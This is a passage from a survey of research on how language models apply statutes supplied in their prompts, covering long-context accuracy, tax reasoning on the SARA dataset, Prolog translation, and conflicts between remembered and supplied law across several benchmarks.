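Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, removed the other two effects as far as possible. They used short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge, with the facts at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. To check that a model could still find the facts, they asked it separately to recite the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower.

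The first filler was a set of essays, which might have distracted the model. With blank spaces instead, accuracy fell less. It still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, another small model, when the blanks came first and the facts came directly before the question.

Finally, the researchers blocked the models from attending to the filler. The models then processed the same text as in the short prompt, but with a gap in the numbering of the tokens' positions. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on maths problems and from 62.8% to 41.7% on multiple-choice questions. Diluted attention can't be the cause, because blocked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues link the drop to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards some positions over others. If that is right, more training on long texts should reduce the drop.

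Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points on maths and 1 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0's rose by 6 points on maths and fell by 4 on multiple-choice questions. The tasks did not include law, and 30,000 tokens is a small fraction of the Korean building law.

### Frontier models in 2026

Current frontier models can use far longer prompts, but their accuracy still falls as the prompt grows. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, reports Anthropic's results on GraphWalks, a test in which the prompt lists the links in a large network. On one task, following links outwards from a starting point, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. A longer prompt also contains a larger network, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

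GraphWalks resembles following cross-references through a legal code. Its other task is to find every point that links directly to a given point, just as finding the exception in Carla's case means finding every section that cites section 1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on this task at a million tokens, and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3. If the skill carries over to statutes, a current model should rarely miss an explicit reference, even in a very long act. But the points have unique labels and no meaning, so the test doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes two nearly identical rules on deposits.

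The newest models still do worse as prompts get longer, though the loss now shows up at hundreds of thousands of tokens and not only at a few thousand. The position of the relevant text in the prompt still affects performance on some tasks, including for models released in 2026. The direct evidence on how models handle near-identical provisions in a long prompt comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 models.

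### Extracting the sections first

A model can shorten its own prompt by reciting the relevant text and then solving the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question. Du and colleagues tested this method on maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, and it raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added about 6 points when there was no filler, so not all of the gain came from the shorter prompt. For GPT-4o, the gain on questions about a set of documents was at most 4 points.

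Lee and Lee's two-step method for building law is similar, except that a program fetches the official text of the listed provisions, so the model can't misquote them. According to *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025), Jurayj and colleagues found that models struggled to apply the relevant US tax rules from a large body of statutes in the prompt. The models did substantially better when they could extract the rules and translate them into a form that a separate program could work through. Part of that gain presumably came from the program's reasoning, not the extraction.

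Extraction has the same weakness as search, because whatever the model leaves out in the first step is missing from the second. If the model reads the whole Deposit Act for Carla's question and copies out only sections 1 and 4, the exception is lost again.

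## Applying a statute that the model has been given

After a model has found the relevant sections of the law in its prompt, it still has to apply them to someone's situation. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) call this statutory reasoning in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They point out that a law usually gives the information needed to decide a case exactly once, while language models learn most things from text that repeats them in many forms.

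To work out Ana's pet fee, a reader has to do every part of the task: match her facts to the conditions in section 1, use the definition in section 2, check the exception in section 3 and do the sum in section 4. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) divides the work into smaller steps. A reader finds the placeholders in each subsection, such as "a taxpayer", works out which refer to the same person, connects the subsections to one another, and fills in the placeholders from the case.

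Connecting subsections is hard because the same person can have a different role in each. Suppose Bob is his mother Alice's dependent and has a young son, Charlie. Bob is the dependent in section 152(a) of the US tax code but the taxpayer in section 152(b)(1), which treats anyone who is another person's dependent as having no dependents. Bob therefore can't claim Charlie. A model that treats Bob only as a taxpayer will miss this.

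### A tax case worked through

Holzenberger and colleagues built the dataset that most of this research uses, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA). It contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 cases the question is whether a statement is true, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes. The nine sections come to about 6,100 tokens, so they all fit in one prompt without any need for search.

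The researchers edited SARA's tax code sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, so an answer that is correct in SARA can be wrong under the real tax code. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it showed the model calculating a couple's 2018 tax as $10,597.68, which was wrong under the real code. According to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), the facts came from a SARA case, which is apparently why OpenAI thought the figure was correct.

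*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes a SARA case in which the sections of the statute depend heavily on one another. Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016. She has maintained the home where she lives with their son, born in January 2000. In 2017 she had a gross income of $236,422, took the standard deduction and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. The question is how much tax she has to pay for 2017.

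| Step | Sections | Result | A likely slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the son a dependent? | 152 | Yes: he is 17 and lives with her | Passing over him, since the case never uses the word "dependent" |
| What is Alice's filing status? | 2 | Surviving spouse: Harold died within the two years before 2017, and she keeps a home for a dependent child | Treating her as single |
| What is her taxable income? | 63, 151 | $236,422 − $10,000 = $226,422 | Forgetting the exemption for her son |
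| What is the income tax? | 1(a) | $35,928.50 + 36% of ($226,422 − $140,000) = $67,040.42 | Taking 36% of the whole income |
| What does she owe as an employer? | 3301, 3306 | 6% of $30,072 = $1,804.32 | Leaving it out, since the question mentions only "tax" |

The total is $68,844.74, and the published answer is $68,844. The $10,000 for the standard deduction and the exemptions is the amount that the published answer implies.

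A mistake about the son would affect most of the calculation. If he were not a dependent, Alice would lose an exemption and would not be a surviving spouse, so a different tax table would apply. The model also has to make an assumption about whether Alice remarried, because this isn't in the case and remarriage would change her status.

Small error rates compound over a long chain of judgements like this. If a model gets each of ten judgements right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole case right only 82% of the time.

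### GPT-3 and invented statutes

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested GPT-3 on 100 of SARA's true-or-false cases, with and without the relevant sections of the statute in the prompt. Guessing would get about half of them right.

| What else the prompt contained | Without the statute | With the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 71% |
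| An instruction to think step by step | 49% | 65% |
| Four similar cases with answers | 53% | 48% |
| Four similar cases and the instruction | 48% | 60% |
| Ten cases with written-out reasoning | 57% | 57% |

Giving the model the statute changed its accuracy by anywhere from a gain of 33 points to a loss of 5. The largest gain overstates the benefit, because the score without the statute was below chance. With 100 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

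GPT-3's recall of the tax code was poor. Without the text, it attributed a rule about brothers and sisters to section 152(d)(2)(A), which covers children. But it also confused neighbouring subparagraphs when given the text. To test whether poor recall explained all of these errors, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates new statutes from nonsense words, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them before.

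In one of them, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or any parkinse. Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any portle or frestes. Asked whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle, GPT-3 restated all three definitions and then concluded that it does. The correct answer is no, because portles appear only in (c).

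On statutes of this size, the simplest in the test, GPT-3 answered 78% of the questions correctly. When each definition had four alternatives instead of two, it answered 69% correctly. In nearly all its errors, it found that a provision applied when it didn't. It did this 2,204 times in 9,000 questions and made the opposite error 61 times. The correct answer was "no" for half of the questions, and GPT-3 got about 49% of those wrong.

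The prompt contained everything needed to answer, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors. Legal formatting doesn't explain them either, since GPT-3 did no better when the same definitions appeared as plain numbered sentences. Some of the errors may have come from misunderstanding the question. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 77% depending on how the researchers phrased it, and two solved examples raised the score on the simplest statutes to 100%. But even with examples, GPT-3 got only 81% right on statutes with definitions nested three deep and three alternatives per definition, and these statutes are still much simpler than many real sections.

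In a related task from COLIEE, a yearly competition, systems receive articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement from the Japanese bar examination, and must decide whether the articles make the statement true. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe this as the closest task to statutory reasoning. By 2023, systems based on GPT-3 had overtaken the smaller fine-tuned models that used to do best, and prompts modelled on how lawyers reason worked better than other prompts.

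### Turning the statute into a program

A language model can also leave the reasoning to other software. SARA comes with a hand-made translation of every section and case into Prolog, a programming language for rules and facts, and a Prolog program that uses it solves every case correctly. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested whether models can write such translations themselves. The method has four steps:

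1. The prompt contains the statutes, the case and an instruction to write a Prolog program.
2. The model writes each relevant rule as a line of code, then adds the facts of the case and the question.
3. A Prolog engine runs the program for up to ten seconds.
4. If the program produces an amount, that is the answer. If it crashes or runs out of time, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

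For Ana and the Deposit Act, the program might look like this:

```
:- dynamic landlord_in_building/1.
deposit(T, X) :- paid_before_move_in(T, X, Kind), Kind \= rent.
late(T) :- days_kept(T, D), D > 21, \+ landlord_in_building(T).
owed(T, Y) :- late(T), deposit(T, X), Y is 2 * X.
```

paid_before_move_in(ana, 300, pet_fee).
days_kept(ana, 25).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "the program cannot show that". The first line lets the program run without any facts about where the landlord lives. Without that line, the program would crash and the system would abstain. The second line is the definition in section 2, the third combines the deadline with the exception, and the fourth is the penalty. The query `owed(ana, Y)` returns 600.

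Abstaining screens out only programs that fail to run. Carla's landlord lives in her building, so he owes her no penalty. If the model left that fact out, the program would still run and would wrongly award her $1,000.

Jurayj and colleagues compared three methods on SARA's 100 tax-amount cases. The model either answered directly, translated both the rules and the facts, or translated only the facts. For the facts-only method, the system already had a hand-made translation of the statutes, and the prompt included five similar cases with their translations. Unlike chat models, reasoning models write out long workings before answering. Each cell gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, then the estimated average cost per case.

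| Model | Direct answer | Translates rules and facts | Translates facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 22 / 78 / 0, $739 | 11 / 43 / 46, $2,099 | 78 / 18 / 4, $469 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 74 / 26 / 0, $304 | 38 / 10 / 52, $250 | 40 / 16 / 44, $379 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 48 / 52 / 0, $533 | 39 / 31 / 30, $229 | 87 / 8 / 5, $248 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 56 / 44 / 0, $6,432 | 75 / 15 / 10, $47 | 81 / 13 / 6, $60 |
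| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0, $299 | 53 / 13 / 34, $123 | 86 / 9 / 5, $16 |

Reasoning models were better at answering directly. Having to translate the rules as well as the facts reduced the number of right answers for every model except o3, mostly because many programs didn't run. It also reduced the number of wrong answers.

When the models had to translate only the facts, the chat models did better than the reasoning models, by a wide margin for DeepSeek and a narrow one for OpenAI. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may try to solve the problem themselves instead of imitating the examples and leaving the solving to Prolog. The high scores in this column depend on people having already translated the statutes and a set of similar cases. Some governments and tax-software companies already do this kind of work, but nobody has done it for most statutes.

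### What a wrong answer costs

In the cost estimates, if the system overstates someone's tax, the cost is the whole overpayment. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true amount, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, which is a real US penalty. Other understatements cost nothing. If the system abstains, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes.

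By this measure, GPT-5's direct answers were worse than always abstaining. It got 76 cases right, but its errors cost an average of $299 per case, compared with $270 for abstaining.

The cost of a model's errors depends more on their size than on their number. When the models translated only the facts, GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5 but cost about 16 times as much. Excluding abstentions, GPT-4.1's eight wrong answers cost about $23,400 in total, while GPT-5's nine cost about $230. One or two very large overpayments could account for most of that difference, and the 90% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's average cost is wider than the average.

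Jurayj and colleagues also had the system run twice and abstain unless both answers agreed. This cut GPT-4.1's average cost from $248 to $40, with 81 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 14 abstentions. For GPT-5, which had made only cheap mistakes, the extra abstentions raised the cost from $16 to $29. With another check, the system accepted GPT-4.1's answer only if the model's direct calculation matched the result from Prolog. All 47 answers that passed were right, but the system abstained on the other 53 cases.

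The measure counts no cost when a system understates tax, even though a taxpayer who pays $4,000 too little still owes the $4,000 and perhaps interest.

### One small question at a time

Prolog needs every fact in a fixed form. In *IMPROMPT*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) keep the structure of a program but let a language model make each judgement in ordinary language. They wrote SARA's nine sections as 114 small functions. For example, the function for the dependent exemption in section 151(c) calls the one that decides who is a dependent under section 152.

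Wu and colleagues then ran these functions in two ways. In the baseline method, the model receives the function and everything it depends on in a single prompt, and its output must follow a set format. In the stepwise method, ordinary software works through the functions, sends the model one question at a time, stores each answer and selects the next question. A third method, natural prompting, gives the model the original statute and question without a program. They tested all three methods on SARA's 276 true-or-false cases.

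| Model | Natural | Baseline | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 49.3% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 58.3% |

The stepwise method did best with all three models, but the differences are small and the scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the three models voted on each case, the stepwise method got 163 cases right and the baseline got 150.

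No experiment isolates why the stepwise method did better, but its design suggests possible reasons. The baseline model has to keep track of every intermediate result itself, which Wu and colleagues expect to become unreliable as prompts get longer. In the stepwise method, software stores the results and follows the branches. The stepwise method also used far fewer tokens, typically about 350 per case compared with 1,200 to 1,500 for the baseline. The output format may matter as well. A baseline model allowed to output only "true" or "false" cannot write out its intermediate steps, whereas the stepwise method requires it to give an answer at each stage.

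Both methods still rely on the model's judgement at the end. For 110 of the 276 cases, the function's result didn't directly answer the question, so the same model had to convert it into a yes or no.

### Newer models on SARA

Stronger models answer most of these true-or-false questions correctly without any program. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with all nine sections in the prompt, and also had each model translate the facts for use with the hand-made Prolog statutes. The table shows six of the models.

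| Model | True or false: direct | True or false: Prolog | Tax owed: direct | Tax owed: Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 83.5% | 41.7% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7% | 85.7% | 72.9% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% |

Prolog used to help most with calculating the tax owed. It still raises GPT-4o's accuracy on that task by 72 points, but GPT-5.1's by only one point. On the true-or-false cases, every model in the table is more accurate when it answers directly, and the difference comes from questions about concepts, such as whether someone is a dependent. Gemini 3 Pro got 92% of the questions without numbers right when it answered directly, but only 80% with Prolog. Prolog probably does worse here because the hand-made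 statutes work only with facts written in one particular form, so a sensible translation fails if it uses a different one.

SARA has been online since 2020, so newer models may have seen it in training. To check, Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick out the original wording of SARA cases from reworded copies. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o at most 29%.

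A model that recognizes a case doesn't necessarily remember the answer, so the researchers also changed the dollar amounts in the cases and recalculated the tax. Averaged over the 12 models, direct accuracy on the tax owed fell from 58% to 53%, and to 50% when the numbers in the statutes changed too. Accuracy with Prolog fell from 83% to 79% after the first change and was 80% after both. Memorized answers can therefore explain only a few points of the direct scores on average.

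Accuracy fell more on the true-or-false cases with numbers. Gemini 3 Pro's direct accuracy dropped from 99% to 86% when the amounts in the cases changed. But the false statements in the new version were wrong by only 1% to 5%, so those questions may simply have been harder.

### Whole tax returns

Real tax returns are much longer than SARA's cases. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) has 51 of them, and in July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every line right on only 32% of its attempts. It got 81% of the individual lines right, but an early mistake often carried through to later lines. The models had particular trouble with the eligibility rules for the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit. They also often calculated the tax from percentage brackets instead of looking it up in the required table, which made the result slightly wrong.

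*Law And Order* (October 2026) uses the same 51 cases with the rules for the 2025 tax year. GPT-6 worked from the taxpayer's information and the tax instructions, and apparently got 83% of the lines right but only 38% of the returns completely right. The change of tax year makes the comparison with results from 2025 inexact, but a much newer model with the instructions in its prompt still made errors on most returns.

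### The misreadings that remain

Dou and colleagues tested o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SARA and several other sets of rules, with the text in the prompt, and had them write Prolog for both the rules and the facts. From the cases that at least one of these models failed, they chose a hard set, which includes 35 questions about the amount of tax owed. The best score on those 35 was 45.8%, by GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialized for programming. Low scores are expected on questions chosen this way, but more reasoning effort didn't consistently raise them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed below 10% on these questions even after several kinds of further training.

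For the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, the researchers compared the models' programs with correct ones. On tax amounts, when the prompt contained no solved examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, where the model chose the right rule but, for instance, gave someone the wrong filing status or missed a dependent. Another 35% were wrong rules, such as the wrong subsection, and 13% were errors in arithmetic or thresholds. Arithmetic errors may be more common when models answer directly, without a program to do the calculations.

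On the questions about state housing law, which Dou and colleagues took from Zheng and colleagues' dataset, 93.5% of the errors were wrong rules. Some of the housing errors may be disagreements about what the question means, however. One question is whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, and the official answer is yes. The statutes in the prompt give jurisdiction to both the district court and municipal courts, but they describe a municipal court as the proper place to start a case where the district court is not operating. A careful reader could therefore answer that eviction cases usually aren't first heard in municipal court. Reasoning errors also occur when AI tools survey the codes of many states.

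## Supplied text that differs from the model's memory

A model that misapplies a statute supplied in its prompt may have misread the text, or it may have answered from a different version that it learned in training. How often the second error can happen depends on what law the model remembers and how much of it is still in force.

### What models remember

*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models' recall of all 306 Chinese national statutes, in 424 dated versions. In one task, the model received the text of a provision with the statute's name and date, and had to give the article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. In another, it received the numbers and had to recite the text.

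The best of the ten models, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. Two DeepSeek models scored about 56%, but Qwen-2.5-Max, in fourth place, scored 24.1%. On average, the ten models named both the right article and the right paragraph about a third as often as they named the right article. When reciting, models sometimes mixed in lines from other articles, invented text, gave an older version than the one requested, or attached the wrong number to a provision. The models with better recall also tended to write better case analyses.

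Web search didn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Xu and colleagues asked Doubao, with search switched on, for article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as it stood on 27 June 2017. Doubao returned article 11 of the 1989 version, a list of the disputes that courts may hear. A 2014 revision had moved that list to article 12.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest current ones have memorized more. In the closed-book part of NitiBench+, Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections models cited with those Thai courts had relied on. Commercial models from the large providers scored an F1 of 0.26 to 0.60. Open models scored at most 0.33, and 53% of the sections cited by one of them, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, didn't exist. Across all the models, most made-up citations named a law that doesn't exist rather than a wrong section number in a real one.

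A real section can still be out of date. The same researchers checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that has since changed or disappeared. A model trained partly on court decisions has presumably learned a lot of outdated law. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the researchers examined scores whether a model used the right version.

### Two opposite failures

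The 2025 amendment to the Deposit Act cut the landlord's time limit from 30 days to 21. Suppose a model learned the old limit and its prompt contains the new one. Ben's tenancy ended 25 days ago, so his landlord is late under the new limit. If the model says the landlord still has time, it has used the old limit from memory instead of the one in its prompt.

A model can give a wrong answer by following supplied text that does not apply to the case. Suppose Dina's tenancy ended in 2024 and her landlord returned the deposit after 25 days. He was on time, because the amendment covers only tenancies that end after it took effect. If the search returns today's section 1, a model that follows it will say he was late. A model can also go wrong by following text that contains errors, for instance because someone copied it badly.

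Training a model to rely more on its prompt would help Ben and hurt Dina. Both prompts contain the same text of section 1, and the model can determine whether to follow it only from the dates.

### Invented amendments

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether models keep to remembered law when given amendments they could not have learned. The researchers hired annotators from law schools to invent changes to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, then compared ways of giving the new law to four small models. They first trained the two general-purpose models on the existing statutes so that there would be old law to override.

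The table gives the range of scores across the four models.

| Task | No update | New article in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the new articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the article that a text comes from | 4–51% | 74–99% | 1–52% |
| Recite the new article exactly | 0–1% | 32–51% | 1–94% |
| Answer a question whose answer the amendment changed | 27–42% | 44–64% | 0–44% |

Putting the new article in the prompt worked best for naming it and fairly badly for reciting it. Naming is much easier, because the question quotes the article, the prompt contains the same words beside the article's number, and the model only has to copy the number. To recite the article, the model has to copy about 124 Chinese characters, and one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. With 99% accuracy per character and independent errors, only 29% of recitations would be perfect. The low scores therefore don't show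 that the models preferred the old law. Some may have reproduced the old text instead of making a copying error, but exact matching marks both as wrong.

Fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect. It severely damaged one model, ChatLaw, whose scores are the low end of each range in the last column. The other three could recite 77% to 94% of the new articles when given the article number, but they were little or no better at identifying an article from its text or applying it.

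The questions about changed outcomes are closest to what a user would ask. With the new article in the prompt, the four models gained 7 to 22 points on these questions, but the best model still got more than a third of them wrong.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of invented revisions, of 31 kinds, such as widening the scope of a rule, adding a condition or changing the length of a criminal sentence. Five models predicted case outcomes. They were reliable when the revision should have made no difference and much weaker when it should have changed the result, as one would expect if they kept applying the old law. Language models adapted better only when the revision changed the criminal sentence. All five models also did worse when a revision was implicit in the wording, so Han and colleagues suspect that the models were partly matching keywords.

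### Altered EU law

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested for the opposite failure, accepting text that is wrong. A language model wrote their 1,127 multiple-choice questions, each about how one EU legal act affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered the questions with no text, with the real text of both acts, and with altered text. The altered text pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it, by changing details such as dates, scope or the relationship between provisions, or by adding misleading background.

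The researchers used "authority" to mean the authority of official-looking text, not of a user who insists on an answer. The prompt also explicitly allowed the models to disregard text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

| Model | No text | Real text | Altered text | Share of real text needed to beat memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 42% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 45% |
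| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 41% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 68% |

The real text raised every model's score by at least 21 points, and the altered text lowered it by at least 14. With the altered text, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the text must have led them to particular wrong options and not just confused them.

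The last column applies the earlier threshold, (*c* − *a*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀), treating altered text as a failed search. Gemini 2.5 Flash would need real text in more than 68% of its prompts to do better than it does from memory. The models that are most accurate from memory need the most reliable text, because they have the most right answers that altered text could turn wrong.

These thresholds are worst cases, since the alterations were designed to mislead and covered the whole text. But even when only a fifth of the text was altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7%, compared with 53.9% with no text.

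Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, but their figures support this only weakly. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same on altered text despite a sixfold difference in size, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. The strongest models' scores fell furthest mostly because they started highest. They also argue that the problem is worse in law than in medicine. That is true of the GPT-OSS models, which still got more than half of a set of medical questions right with altered text, but the other five models scored below 20% on those questions.

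It is also debatable how far this behaviour is a fault. A model was wrong to follow the supplied text here, but right to do so in *LeKUBE*, where the invented text counted as the law. An altered effective date can look exactly like a real amendment, and unless it contradicts something else in the prompt, a model can reject it only by relying on its memory. A model that did so routinely would be wrong about Ben. The builder of a legal tool therefore has to make sure that the text comes from a sound source, rather than leave this problem to the model.

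### Real text from the wrong date

A legal tool is probably more likely to supply real law from the wrong date than law that someone has tampered with. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of wrong-date law on 13 open models, using 1,670 Thai cases. They gave the models the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand today.

In a case decided in 2014, a woman claimed her late sister's old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim because the section then in force did not include siblings among the heirs who could receive the money. A 2015 amendment added siblings. Given the current text, a model cited the right section and answered that the woman could receive the money.

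In cases where the legislature had later amended the law, supplying the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points out of 10. The average loss was 0.45 points in the 428 cases where the amendment had changed the rule at issue, and there was no loss in the 331 cases where only the wording had changed. Where the legislature had repealed a section, there was no current text to supply, and the average loss was 0.79 points.

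Thailand's Bankruptcy Act used to protect good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections". A 1999 amendment replaced those words with a reference to section 115 alone, and this small edit reversed the answer in one of the cases.

Stronger models tended to lose more points. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while OpenThaiGPT 8B lost 0.09 and 0.48. A model that makes good use of the text in its prompt presumably loses more when that text is out of date. The models kept citing the right section numbers, and citation F1 fell by only 0.04 on the cases where the rule had changed, so checking the citations would hardly reveal the problem.

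### Choosing between old and new law

In that experiment the researchers chose the version of the law, but in practice someone has to work out which version governs the facts, and models do this badly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from after 2021, when a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes. Half apply the Code, and half apply the older law because the events took place earlier. Nine models read the facts and claims from samples of these cases, without any statutory text, and had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version.

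All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the older law. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the same models could identify whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law. The gap is smaller in newer models, but Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, still scored 71.7% on new-law cases and 32.3% on old-law cases.

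Many of the models did better when they were reminded to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applies retroactively, without being told which version to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from 13.5% to 47.4%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 1.4% to 11.3%. Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases, so it is unclear whether it helps models choose the right version or simply makes them choose older law more often, which would lower their scores on new-law cases.

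### Dates in the prompt

A prompt can also state when each version applies. Dina could write that the 30-day limit covers tenancies that ended before the amendment took effect and the 21-day limit covers later ones. There is some evidence that this works. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a study in which outdated documents led a model to change correct answers. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models.

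Labeling a provision as current may not be enough to make a model rely on it over its memory. The search system in *LeKUBE* marked every provision as the "previous" or "latest" version. With its results in the prompt, the models scored 23% to 45% on the questions about changed outcomes, about the same as with no text. But those were small, older models, and the search may have missed the right article of the law.

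A program can avoid the choice by removing the wrong versions before the model sees them. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this with 312 questions on German law whose answers depend on an amendment. One is whether a tenant could object to a termination notice by email in February 2025. The tenant could, because the requirement for a signed letter had ended on 1 January. Another is whether, in March 2017, a police officer could order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge on duty. The officer could not, because the exception for traffic offences came into force that August.

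Their program finds the date in the question, discards every version of the law that was not in force then, and searches the rest. The table shows how often the models reached the right conclusion. The first two rows cover amendments made after the models' training data ends, and the other three cover questions that an older version of the law governs.

| Model | Governing version | No text | Web search | Search filtered by date |
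|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

The scores without text are probably too low, because the prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, even when there were none, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of its 113 questions. Web search is a better comparison, and the filtered search scored higher than it for every model. On the questions governed by old law, web search scored 20 to 24 points lower when the events dated from before late 2014, perhaps because search engines favour current versions of statutes.

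Some of the advantage over web search may come from searching a clean collection of statutes rather than from the filter. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some of the questions, but they give no figure. The Thai experiments measured the effect of the filter alone. Limiting the search to law in force on the day of the decision raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, roughly half the gain from supplying the right version directly. Models that rarely used the search tool gained almost nothing.

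A filter needs an archive of old versions, and not every country publishes one. Prior and colleagues had to use a private website because Germany has no official archive that a program can read. A model can reconstruct old versions from the amending acts, but this is risky. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, another study found that models' consolidated texts were exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

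The filter also needs the right date, which may not be obvious from the question. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 2023 court decision about a 2016 guarantee, where the law changed in between. A program that picks out 2023 will discard the version of the law that governs the guarantee and give the model the new one.

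## Legal essays and law outside the statute

Most of the tests so far require only a short answer, such as an option, an amount of tax or a section number. Lawyers more often have to write an opinion, which means spotting the issues in a set of facts and arguing each one to a conclusion. Giving a model the right provisions seems to help less with this, partly because an opinion also depends on law that isn't in any statute.

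### German examination cases

The 81 cases in *GPBam* come from a University of Passau course that prepares students for Germany's state examination in law. Students get four hours to write a *Gutachten*, an opinion that takes every issue through the same four steps. For Ben's deposit, the steps might run like this:

1. Ben's landlord may have missed the deadline in section 1.
2. Section 1 gives a landlord 21 days after the tenancy ends.
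3. Ben's tenancy ended 25 days ago.
4. His landlord has therefore missed the deadline.

A case in the course typically raises eight topics. The facts average 924 words and mention about four provisions, while the reference solution averages 7,080 words and cites about 52 provisions from 12 statutes. Whoever writes the opinion therefore has to work out most of the governing law unaided.

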